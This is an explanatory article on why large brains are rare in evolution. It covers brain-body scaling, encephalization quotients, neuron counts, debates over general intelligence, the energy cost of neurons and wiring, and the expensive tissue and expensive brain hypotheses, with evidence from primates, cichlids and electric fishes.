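# Biological costs and limits on the evolution of large brains

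## Measuring brain size and intelligence across species

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that mammal brains range from less than 0.1 g in the Etruscan shrew to more than 9 kg in some large whales. Body size accounts for most of that variation. Great apes, dolphins, parrots and crows have brains that are large for their bodies, but most animals do not. This is puzzling if intelligence is useful. An animal that can remember where it found food, or solve a problem its ancestors never met, should leave more young than a less intelligent neighbour, and over enough generations large brains should become widespread.

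Most proposed explanations for the limits on large brains are that brain tissue uses a lot of energy and grows slowly, and that a large brain may be of little use until its owner has spent years learning. A less tested explanation, the control hypothesis, is that selection for general intelligence runs into a limit because natural selection is less able to keep the behaviour of more intelligent minds serving reproduction. The online essay *human intelligence may be alignment limited* describes this as value drift (change in what an agent pursues as it learns) and argues that the harm from drift at some point outweighs the gain in ability.

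### Why a useful brain can stop growing

Biologists compare costs and benefits in a single currency, fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, and so of genes, to later generations. Energy that goes into neurons can't also go into milk, muscle or fat, so a larger brain nearly always means less of something else. This is a trade-off, and it has a simple mathematical form. Let B(x) be the extra surviving offspring an animal can expect from a brain of size x, and C(x) the offspring it forgoes by growing and running that brain. Fitness is highest where B(x) − C(x) is highest. For smooth curves with a peak somewhere in the middle, that is the point where the next gram of brain adds exactly as much as it costs:

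B′(x) = C′(x)

Suppose, for illustration, that having a brain gains an animal four offspring over its life and loses it two. The brain is worth having, but if one more gram would gain the animal 0.01 offspring and lose it 0.02, selection will favour a slightly smaller brain. So even if intelligence helps an animal, more of it may not help more. Limits can affect both the gains and the losses. Brain tissue that uses a lot of energy makes the losses rise faster with brain size, while the gains would rise more slowly if the animal increasingly used its intelligence for things other than reproduction.

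The most intelligent animals in a population are not necessarily the fittest. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, suggest that fitness may follow an inverted U, rising with intelligence and then falling as investment in intelligence takes resources from growth and reproduction. Modern humans with higher intelligence test scores tend to live longer, but Burkart and colleagues think this may be an anomaly, perhaps because people today hardly face the trade-off.

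### Brain size and body size

Larger bodies need larger brains for quite dull reasons. There are more touch nerves to monitor, bigger retinas to read and more muscle fibres to control, as Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains, and none of this makes the animal any smarter. For about a century biologists have described the relationship with a power law:

brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

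On logarithmic axes, the relationship between brain size and body size across species is a straight line with slope b. The slope is less than one, so larger species have smaller brains relative to their bodies. Theories that link brain size to the body's surface area predict that b is about 2/3, while those that link it to metabolism predict 3/4.

The encephalization quotient (EQ), which the psychologist Harry Jerison developed, measures how far a species sits above or below the line. It divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass that the formula predicts for a typical mammal of that weight, with both masses in grams:

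EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A human with a 65 kg (65,000 g) body has a predicted brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 g. An actual brain mass of 1,350 g is about seven times that, so the EQ is about 7. A chimpanzee with a 400 g brain and a 45 kg body has a predicted brain mass of 152 g and an EQ of about 2.6.

Much of EQ's appeal is that these results look sensible, but EQ has body mass in its denominator, and body mass evolves too. If a lineage shrinks to half its weight and keeps the same brain, its EQ rises by about 59 percent. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) assembled the largest set of fossil and living mammals up to that time and found that the major shifts in brain-body scaling often came mainly from marked changes in body size. In Cosmos' *How mammals evolved big brains*, Smaers gives the example of the California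 sea lion, which is remarkably intelligent but has a small brain for its body size.

Fossils add a further difficulty because researchers have to estimate body mass from bones. Most authors had placed one of two rapid increases in whale EQ around 34 million years ago. In *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, Waugh and Thewissen (2021) found that earlier studies had estimated body size inconsistently on either side of that date, and that this had produced a spurious pattern.

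Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted brain and body mass for 1,504 mammal species and found a curve, even on logarithmic scales, so the straight line now looks wrong. For the same proportional increase in body mass, brain mass rises about 44 percent less among the largest mammals than among the smallest. A single curve fitted better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals, which suggests that many of the differences biologists had tried to explain between groups came from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship.

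Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, then found much the same curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. In their sperm whale example, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg, while the curve predicts about 7 kg. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kg, so it is only two-thirds of the size predicted by the line but slightly larger than the curve predicts.

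It is still unclear why the relationship bends. If the cause were that large animals couldn't supply enough energy to their brains, adding metabolic rate to the model should straighten the curve, but when Venditti and colleagues tried this with 572 mammals, the curve remained. Baker and colleagues traced it instead to variation within species. In larger-bodied species, bigger individuals have only slightly bigger brains than smaller ones, and once the model allowed for this, the curve across species disappeared. This finding doesn't explain why brain size increases so little with body size within those species.

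After accounting for the curve, large relative brain size is rare in the history of mammals as well as among living species. Venditti and colleagues found a sustained trend towards larger relative brain size only in rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed about 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

### Counting neurons

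Even a perfect correction for body size would not account for differences between species in the number of neurons per gram of brain. Primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size, and humans have about 86 billion, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. *Bird brains* describes work by Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted the cells in songbird and parrot brains and found about twice as many neurons as in primate brains of similar mass, with a high proportion in the forebrain. This helps explain how a raven can match a great ape on a set of cognitive tests with a far smaller brain.

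Neuron counts are probably a better guide to cognitive ability than EQ, but other measures are still useful. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that the rate at which a bird species invents new behaviours correlates with absolute brain size, relative brain size and the number of neurons in the pallium (the outer part of the forebrain). Among primates, absolute brain volume predicts cognitive performance better than measures that correct for body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* cites that result, but argues that relative brain size better reflects how much an animal invests in its brain. A 400 g brain is a much greater burden for a chimpanzee than for a whale. Relative size is therefore the more natural measure for questions about biological costs, while neuron number or absolute size is more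 natural for questions about ability.

### Comparing species that share ancestors

Biologists usually test an explanation for large brains by comparing many species to see whether brain size correlates with a trait such as diet or social group size. But species are not independent pieces of evidence. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, for example, may all have inherited their large brains from one large-brained ancestor, so counting them as four separate cases risks counting one evolutionary event four times.

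Comparative studies correct for shared ancestry with a dated family tree. An ordinary regression treats each species' departure from the fitted line as independent. A phylogenetic regression treats the departures of two species as correlated in proportion to how much evolutionary history they share. A chimpanzee and a bonobo, which separated recently, count for little more than one data point, while a chimpanzee and a bat count for nearly two. The resulting slope estimates how two traits changed together along the branches of the tree.

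Traits that change together are still only correlated. If fruit-eating primates have larger brains, the reason may be that finding fruit takes intelligence or that fruit supplies the energy a large brain needs, and the regression would look the same either way. Habits also tend to occur together. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, point out that leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, range over less ground and use tools less than primates with broader diets. Any one of these habits could seem to explain brain size when another is the actual cause.

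Correcting for body size can also lead to wrong conclusions. Most of the studies reviewed in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* concluded that some feature of the environment had selected for relative brain size, without considering that it might have acted on body size and changed the ratio that way. Baker and colleagues add that some known correlates of relative brain size may be artefacts of fitting a straight line. Comparative studies are still useful, since a correlation that holds up with better data and a better model can rule out many explanations, but establishing cause requires experiments that change brain size and measure the effects.

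### Is general intelligence a real ability?

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including new ones. A fixed skill serves only one task, though it can look very clever. A digging wasp, for example, measures the hole where it will place its larva and a prey item, but if interrupted partway, it has to start the whole sequence again. Burkart and colleagues regard the evolution of more flexible abilities as a puzzle because these seem to need much more brain tissue than fixed skills. They also help an animal survive only after a period of learning, which may, through bad luck, never produce the skill the animal needs.

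People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure general intelligence by using a statistical technique called factor analysis to summarise this pattern in a single number per person, known as g. In humans, g typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in test performance. In mice the figure is similar, mostly between 30 and 40 percent. The evidence from apes is more mixed. A study of 99 chimpanzees found a g factor, and genes accounted for about 53 percent of the differences in it, but an earlier analysis of 106 chimpanzees found no single factor. The earlier analysis also found none in two-year-old children, so the tests may be the reason.

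Researchers use a capital G for the equivalent pattern between species, where each species gets one score. In a 2006 analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory task, G correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings. Another team scored 62 primate species on published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food, and a single factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation. Both versions of G correlate with brain size. However, *A Modular Mind?* analysed individual animals from seven primate species and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in individual scores and to the choice of species, most of which had similar G scores.

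They conclude that the evidence favours a real general ability in primates and mice, but they call for more validation, especially in primates. Shuker and colleagues reject the inference, calling general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", because correlated scores can arise in many ways. For example, good stereo vision and nimble hands would help a primate on many different tests. Field reports have a different bias, because observers of a species that lives in large groups watch more individuals at once and will record more of every behaviour, including deception and tool use.

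A simple calculation, based on an argument the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made in 1916, shows how easily such correlations appear. If two tests each draw at random on 40 percent of a large pool of small, unrelated mental components of equal weight, their scores will correlate at about 0.4, even though no component is general and none could be called intelligence.

In their reply, Burkart and colleagues largely accept that g may emerge from many interacting processes, but they think this matters little because selection can act on an emergent property if it has real effects on how well an animal copes. They also argue that an artefact would not correlate with brain size or with tests of self-control, as G does. This is a fair answer to the charge about field reports, particularly because G from field reports correlates with G from laboratory tasks, where group size can't inflate the count.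 It is a weaker answer to the point about eyes and hands, which could affect both kinds of evidence and are also associated with larger brains. G seems to be a useful summary of how primate species differ, but the correlations don't establish that it is a single faculty that evolution enlarged.

Newer studies have added species without settling the argument. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a common factor in another bird, and *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports one in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests validate it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a sample of individuals and does not measure how general any one individual's abilities are, a limit that more replication will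 not remove. A population of quite inflexible animals could show a strong g if some of them were healthier than the rest.

Burkart and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which an animal learns to solve a problem in one setting and researchers see whether it can use the solution in another. A bird with an excellent memory for hidden seeds may or may not remember other things unusually well, and as of 2017 researchers had seldom checked.

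## What a brain costs to run

Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, puts the power use of the human brain at about 20 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so a day's use is:

20 × 86,400 = 1,728,000 joules

1,728,000 / 4,184 = 413 kilocalories

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's body mass but uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest. In other vertebrates the brain's share is between 2 and 10 percent, according to Herculano-Houzel's *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011). Estimates of the human brain's energy use vary. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives about 17 watts, or 351 kcal a day, while Herculano-Houzel's estimate is 25 watts, or 516 kcal a day.

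If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10 percent larger would use an extra 2 watts, or about 41 kcal a day. That is only the energy in about 10 grams of sugar, but it adds up to about 15,000 kcal a year. The animal also needs the extra energy every day, even when food is scarcest.

### From glucose to signals

Blood delivers glucose and oxygen, which brain cells use to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers most of the work inside a cell. One molecule of glucose yields 30 to 32 molecules of ATP. Brain cells use most of this ATP to move ions (electrically charged atoms) across their membranes. A neuron at rest has far more sodium outside than inside, far more potassium inside than outside, and a voltage across its membrane. When the neuron fires, sodium rushes in and potassium flows out, and a protein called the sodium-potassium pump then restores the difference.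 Each cycle of the pump uses one ATP molecule to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, as Karbowski explains in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014).

Each step in passing a signal to another neuron uses energy. An electrical pulse called an action potential travels down the axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. At the synapse, where the axon meets the next cell, calcium flows in and triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, which must then pump out the sodium that enters. Neighbouring cells collect the used transmitter for recycling.

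Jamadar and colleagues give separate energy budgets for grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and synapses, and white matter, which is mostly long axons. The shares don't add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding.

| Use of energy | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 70% | 18% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 20% | 58% |
| General upkeep of cells | 11% | 24% |

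Synaptic transmission uses 49 percent of grey matter's energy. Action potentials use 9 percent, calcium activity at the synapse 8 percent, and transmitter recycling 4 percent.

These shares are largely calculated. Researchers estimate how many sodium ions enter at each step, divide by three to get the ATP the pumps need, and multiply by how often neurons fire. The results can change a lot with the inputs. The first estimate, for rat cortex, attributed 47 percent to action potentials and 34 percent to the currents in receiving cells, according to *Synapses*. It relied on data from the squid giant axon, which wastes energy because sodium and potassium cross the membrane at the same time and partly cancel each other out. Mammalian axons are more efficient, letting in only 25 percent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*.

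In a revised budget in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, action potentials use 22 percent of the energy, still more than twice the share in Jamadar and colleagues' review. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but in every budget signalling uses most of the grey matter's energy.

### Rest, hard thinking and famine

A brain at rest uses nearly all of this energy. Ions constantly leak across membranes, so the pumps can't stop, and neurons keep firing while an animal sits still, partly to consolidate memories. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that even deep anaesthesia, which blocks signalling, only halves the brain's energy use.

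Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a demanding task raises it by about 5 percent, and *The restless brain* reports that the increase is often below 5 percent. For a brain using 20 watts, a 5 percent increase is 1 watt, or less than one extra kilocalorie per hour. The increase can be larger in the regions a task engages. Herculano-Houzel cites a rise of 8 to 12 percent in ATP production in the visual cortex when people look at a stimulus. Activity in some other regions falls at the same time.

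"Rest" in these experiments usually means lying awake in a scanner, where people still remember things and make plans. The 5 percent is therefore the extra energy used when they switch to a set task, and thought in general must use more. Still, an animal could save very little energy by avoiding difficult problems. The energy use that matters for natural selection is mostly what the brain needs whether or not the animal has a problem to solve.

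An animal also cannot switch its brain off when food runs short. The body may carry weeks of energy as fat, but the brain has almost no reserves of its own. In Richardson's *Ask an Expert* (2019), the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin explains that energy stores would take up space and lengthen the wiring. If blood stops reaching the brain, a person loses consciousness within seconds and suffers permanent damage within minutes. If the glucose supply fails, it can cause seizures, coma and the death of neurons.

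Several mechanisms protect the brain's energy supply. Neurons absorb glucose mainly through transporters that don't depend on insulin, and when blood sugar is low, the blood-brain barrier makes more of its main glucose transporter. During a long fast, the liver also turns fat into ketones, which neurons can use in place of some of the glucose, but the brain still needs a large and steady supply of energy.

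Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain uses about 180 kcal a day. In months when fruit is scarce, wild females take in at most about 1,800 kcal a day and lose weight, even though the brain uses only about a tenth of that intake. A brain with twice as many neurons would need another 180 kcal a day.

A little evidence suggests that the brain can use less energy under strain. NeuWrite West's *Ask a Neuroscientist* describes brain scans of runners who covered nearly 3,000 miles in 64 days. Their grey matter temporarily shrank in many parts of the cortex. But the scans measured volume rather than energy use, and the strain of a race differs from that of a famine, so they are weak evidence about whether a brain can safely use less energy.

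### The cost of a neuron

Researchers long assumed that larger brains had larger neurons and that each of these used more energy. Herculano-Houzel tested this by combining published measurements of glucose use in awake animals with her own group's neuron counts for mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold across the six species, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no tendency to rise with brain size. The average was about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, which for a human gives:

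86 billion neurons × 6 kcal per billion = 516 kcal a day

On this account, a human neuron uses about as much energy as a mouse neuron, and the human brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons.

Six species is a small sample, however, and it includes no elephants or whales, so a weak trend could easily be missed. The average also combines neurons that differ widely in energy use. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that contains about 80 percent of all neurons. The extra energy a larger brain needs therefore depends on where the new neurons are. At Herculano-Houzel's rate for the cortex, 10 percent more cortical neurons in a human would use about 25 kcal a day.

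Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the energy use of mammal brains rises with brain volume to the power 0.86, so larger brains use less energy per unit of volume. By that rule, a brain 10 percent larger uses 8.5 percent more energy, which would reduce the extra 41 kcal to about 35. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that larger brains in such comparisons often have fewer neurons per gram. Among primates, neuron density falls only slightly as brains grow, so the proportional estimate of 41 kcal is probably closer for humans.

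If Herculano-Houzel is right that each neuron uses a fixed amount of energy, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would use about as much energy as a human's. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that such a brain would weigh 45 kg, and suggests that it would need far too much energy. On Herculano-Houzel's account, the animal's problem would instead be building and carrying the brain.

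### Communication and computation

The brain's energy budget can also be divided by what its signals do. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated communication from computation, a distinction that *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) explains. Communication moves information without changing it, as when the optic nerve carries visual information from the eye. Computation transforms an input into an output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as an estimator that uses its inputs to predict something about their source and expresses the result in the timing of its pulses.

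Jamadar and colleagues estimate that long-range communication in the brain uses up to 35 times as much energy as computation in local circuits. The exact ratio depends on how a model separates the two, because the current that delivers a signal to a neuron is also part of that neuron's computation. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a larger brain uses energy mainly for communication between its neurons.

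Energy also limits how much those neurons can communicate. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that the cortex's energy supply can support an average of about five action potentials per neuron per second in a rat and fewer than one in a human. Individual neurons can fire much faster, so most must be quiet at any moment. Estimates of the most efficient proportion of neurons active at once range from 1 to 16 percent. A typical cortical synapse also fails to release transmitter for 50 to 90 percent of incoming signals, which halves the energy use of grey matter. These failures need not lose information, because each neuron has around 10,000 synapses.

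### Wiring, delay and noise

Adding neurons increases the amount of wiring for a geometric reason. Suppose that the number of long-distance fibres rises in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G, and that each fibre has to cross a distance proportional to the brain's width, which grows as the cube root of G. If fibres stay equally thick, the volume of white matter, W, follows:

W ∝ G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3)

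Grey matter is also slightly thicker in larger brains, which lowers the predicted exponent to about 1.23. This matches the value Laughlin and Sejnowski report across 59 mammal species. Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. White matter has less than 7 percent of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but close to 80 percent in whales and elephants (Werbos and Wack, 2026, *Beyond scaling*).

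Brains can reduce these demands by connecting fewer of their neurons over long distances. In rodents, white matter volume rises roughly with the square of the number of cortical neurons, according to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, so twice the neurons need about four times the white matter. For primates, Werbos and Wack cite an exponent of only 1.08, so twice the neurons need little more than twice the white matter. But each neuron then connects directly to a smaller part of the brain. In the cortex, two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, while distant neurons have about a one in a million chance.

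Longer fibres also take longer to carry a signal. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, according to Scientific American. In humans, signals between the hemispheres take a few milliseconds along thick motor fibres and more than 15 along thin prefrontal ones.

Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40 percent faster, but doubles its energy use and quadruples its volume. The extra bulk pushes neurons further apart, which lengthens the wiring between them. Myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons, also speeds up signals, but according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, thicker axons and thicker myelin increase energy use even when the fibre is idle.

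As a compromise, large brains add a few thick, fast fibres and keep the rest thin. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that the thickest axon in its human samples was 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, compared with 6.5 in a macaque, although most axons are about equally thick in large and small brains. The thick fibres don't fully make up for the greater distance signals must travel. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* suggests that the remaining delays may have favoured giving the left and right hemispheres different jobs, so that tasks less often have to wait for a signal from the other side.

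Making neurons smaller would fit more of them into the same space, but noise limits how thin their axons can be. Ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane, sometimes open at random because heat jostles them. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick axon with many channels, but it can set off a false action potential in a very thin one. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites work that puts the smallest reliable axon at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres across, though Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The average axon in the cortex is only about 0.3 micrometres across, so either limit leaves little room to shrink.

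Precision takes a lot of energy even above that limit. The ratio of signal to noise rises only with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many channels and four times the energy. Spreading information over many unreliable neurons therefore uses less energy than sending it through a few precise ones.

The minimum width of an axon is close to a hard limit, at least for neurons that signal with ion channels. It restricts how tightly a brain can pack its wiring, but not how large the brain can be. Energy use, wiring volume and delay only make a larger brain more of a burden, and some animals bear a greater burden than humans do for at least part of the brain. Werbos and Wack cite a count of about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of a pilot whale, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex. Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit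 comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead: "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it."

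## How animals meet the energy cost of a larger brain

Over the long run, the energy an animal takes in has to cover everything its body does:

intake = brain + other organs + movement + growth + reproduction

A human brain 10 percent larger would need another 41 kcal a day. The person would have to take in 41 kcal more or use 41 kcal less on the body's other needs. The brain's energy supply also has to be steady.

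Some of these sources of energy reduce an animal's fitness more than others. Richer food may fuel a larger brain without reducing the number of offspring. Having fewer young also frees energy, but it directly lowers fitness, so the animal has to compensate in some other way, such as by living longer. The effect of shrinking an organ falls somewhere in between, depending on how much the animal needs it. The best-known proposal is that humans and other primates saved energy by having a smaller gut.

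### The expensive tissue hypothesis

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis in 1995 to explain how humans meet the energy needs of a large brain. A human brain is about 1 kg heavier than that of an average mammal of the same body size, and they estimated that it uses 14.6 watts instead of 3. Yet the human body as a whole seemed to use no more energy at rest than the average mammal's. If so, some other tissue must use less energy to offset the brain's higher use.

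Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives these figures for a 65 kg man, whose body uses about 91 watts at rest:

| Tissue | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 11% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 8% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 19% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15% |
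| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 15% |

The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut make up less than 7 percent of the body's mass but use 68 percent of its resting energy. Aiello and Wheeler compared each organ with the mass they would expect in a 65 kg primate. Together the five organs weigh almost exactly what they should, 4.40 kg against an expected 4.45 kg. But the brain is 850 g heavier than expected, and the gut is 781 g lighter, at about 60 percent of its expected mass. The energy balances as well:

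extra brain: 0.85 kg × 11.2 W/kg = 9.5 W

missing gut: 0.78 kg × 12.2 W/kg = 9.5 W

The human brain is larger than expected for our body size, and the gut is smaller. The extra brain tissue uses about 197 kcal a day, and the reduction in gut tissue saves about the same amount. The close match is probably partly luck, since the expected masses come from lines fitted through only 26 species for the brain and 22 for the gut.

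Aiello argues that only the gut could have supplied the energy for a larger brain. The heart has to pump blood around the whole body, the kidneys have to concentrate urine, and the liver has to store the glucose that the brain uses. Muscle uses so little energy per kilogram that a person would have to replace 19 kg of it, or 70 percent, with tissue that used none to free enough energy. Gut size is more flexible because it depends on diet. Leaves digest slowly and need a large gut, while an animal that eats ripe fruit, oily seeds or meat can manage with a smaller one.

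Other primates seemed to fit the same pattern. Across 18 species, those with large guts for their body size tended to have small brains for their body size, with a correlation of −0.69. Siamangs, which spend more time eating leaves than fruit, have larger guts and smaller brains than lar gibbons, which prefer fruit.

The fossil evidence is less direct, since guts don't fossilise. *Homo ergaster*, which appeared a little after 2 million years ago, had a brain of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70 percent larger than the average for the earlier australopithecines. It also had a narrower abdomen, and Aiello infers from this that it had a smaller gut and a richer diet.

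Aiello calls this change in diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, as opposed to a "prime mover". A richer diet made it possible to fuel a larger brain, but the advantage of having one could have come from something else, such as living in larger groups. The expensive tissue hypothesis is therefore about how humans met the energy needs of a larger brain, and it is compatible with most explanations of why a larger brain was useful.

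### A test in 100 mammals

The correlation across 18 primates was calculated without correcting for shared ancestry. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) reports that the correlation held when Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik made that correction in 2006. An analysis of a much larger dataset then gave a different result.

Ana Navarrete, working with van Schaik and Isler, dissected mammals and weighed their organs. The team's results, published in 2011, covered 191 specimens of 100 species, 23 of them primates. Species with larger brains for their body size did not have smaller guts, or a smaller size of any other organ the team weighed.

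Aiello and Wheeler both replied that they had meant to explain human brains, and that their 1995 paper had allowed for other ways of supplying the energy. This defence is reasonable for humans, particularly because Navarrete's sample included none. But among the 23 primate species in the sample, larger brains went with larger guts, which doesn't support the hypothesis either. Isler suggested that this result might come from an error in measuring body size. The team had removed stored fat before weighing the bodies, but lemurs and some other small-brained primates store fat in unusual places such as their tails. The primates were also all captive, and captive animals are often too fat or too thin.

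In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello called the new data a significant improvement on the data she and Wheeler had used. She thought the new data pointed to a combination of causes, including a smaller gut, more body fat and an efficient way of walking.

Comparing organs across species might also miss a real trade-off because, as Tsuboi and colleagues point out, it assumes that the species have the same total energy budget. Suppose one species has 100 kcal a day for its brain and gut, and uses 30 for the brain and 70 for the gut, while another has 150 kcal and uses 50 for the brain and 100 for the gut. The second species uses more on both, even though in either species any extra energy for the brain would have to come from the gut. Navarrete's result is good evidence against a general rule that large-brained mammals have small guts, but it doesn't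 rule out that some lineages met the energy needs of a larger brain by reducing their guts.

Navarrete found that mammals with larger brains carried less fat, most clearly among females and wild animals. Fat tissue uses little energy itself, but it is heavy to carry and slows an animal's escape. She proposes that fat and intelligence both protect against famine, since a clever animal can look for other food when its usual food runs out. Fat also cannot fully sustain a large brain during a famine, because ketones from fat can supply only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's energy (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022, *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*).

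The link between brain size and body fat disappeared among the primates, and humans are a clear exception to it. Fat makes up 14 to 26 percent of a healthy human adult's body, compared with 3 to 10 percent of a chimpanzee's or bonobo's. Navarrete suggests that humans can have both a large brain and this much fat because walking on two legs reduces the energy needed to carry the extra weight.

### Cichlids and electric fishes

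Fish are a useful test because they don't use energy to keep warm. Gram for gram, their brain tissue uses about as much energy as a mammal's, but their bodies as a whole use less than a tenth as much. A brain of a given size therefore takes a larger share of a fish's energy than of a mammal's.

Tsuboi and colleagues studied cichlids from Lake Tanganyika in Africa, where related species eat anything from algae to other fish. They weighed the brains and measured the intestines of 490 fish from 54 species. After correcting for shared ancestry and allowing for body mass, sex, diet and the depth at which each species lives, they found that species with longer guts had smaller brains.

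The effect in cichlids was small, with a slope of −0.013 on logarithmic scales (95 percent credible interval −0.022 to −0.003). A gut twice as long predicts a brain about 0.9 percent lighter, and a gut ten times as long predicts one about 3 percent lighter. Gut length is also only a rough guide to how much energy a gut uses. The cichlid data support a trade-off between brain and gut, but these figures suggest that it explains little of the variation in brain size among cichlids.

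Tsuboi and colleagues looked for a link between brain size and total energy use in 707 fish from 71 species, a sample that included earlier measurements. They had no direct measurements of energy use, so they used depth as a substitute, because fish that live deeper generally use less energy at rest. They found no link, but depth may be too indirect a measure to detect one. Larger-brained species did have larger eggs and looked after their young for longer.

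The elephantnose fish (*Gnathonemus petersii*) is a mormyrid, one of a family of African fishes that use weak electric discharges to find prey and communicate. Its brain makes up about 3 percent of its body mass. In *Brain and body oxygen requirements of Gnathonemus petersii*, Nilsson estimated that the brain accounts for about 60 percent of the oxygen the fish uses, three times the share in humans.

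Energy savings elsewhere in the body seem unlikely to support a brain that uses 60 percent of the total. A fish that uses 100 units of energy, 10 of them in its brain, would have to cut use in the rest of its body from 90 units to 40 for the brain to reach that share without raising the total. If the rest of the body still used 90 units, the total would have to rise to 225.

In 2016, Kimberley Sukhum, Bruce Carlson and colleagues measured how much oxygen 30 of the more than 200 species of mormyrid fish used at rest, and how well they coped when oxygen ran low. Neuroscience News' *Why Big Brains Are Rare* reports that species with larger brains used more oxygen and tolerated low oxygen less well. There was little sign that their other organs were smaller, although an earlier and much smaller comparison had found a reduced gut and stomach in the elephantnose fish. Their higher demand for oxygen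 may keep large-brained mormyrids in oxygen-rich places such as fast rivers, while smaller-brained species can also live in swamps.

Carlson explains the conflicting studies by proposing that an animal can support a moderately larger brain by saving energy elsewhere, but a very large brain requires it to use more energy overall. The two fish families fit this explanation well, since a cichlid's brain averages only 0.07 percent of its body mass. But the families also differ in diet, habitat and senses, and two families are weak evidence for a general rule.

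In *Intraspecific Energetic Trade-Offs and Costs of Encephalization Vary from Interspecific Relationships*, Sukhum, Freiler and Carlson (2019) studied individual fish within three mormyrid species and found different patterns from those between species. The link between brain size and metabolic rate across species therefore doesn't mean that a larger brain automatically raises a fish's metabolic rate. In *The Costs of a Big Brain*, Sukhum (2018) concludes that brain size and energy use evolved together, through adaptations particular to each species.

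### The expensive brain hypothesis

Results like these are easier to reconcile if a smaller gut is only one possible way to free energy for the brain. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, which Isler and van Schaik set out in *The Expensive Brain* (2009), a species can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by taking in more energy, by using less for digestion, movement, growth or reproduction, or by any combination of these.

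The hypothesis that animals fuel a larger brain by saving energy elsewhere or getting more food is hard to disprove, because the energy has to come from somewhere. If a large-brained species doesn't have a small gut, it must have some other saving or an extra source of food. The hypothesis becomes testable when it predicts which species will have large brains. For example, if a brain's energy needs limit its size, species that regularly go through lean seasons should have smaller brains, even if they would benefit from being cleverer.

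Isler and van Schaik tested the hypothesis on the largest sample of mammals assembled up to that time. As it predicts, relatively large-brained species had fewer young per year. Some carnivores avoided this reduction because other group members helped feed the young. These exceptions suggest that a shortage of energy slowed reproduction in the other species.

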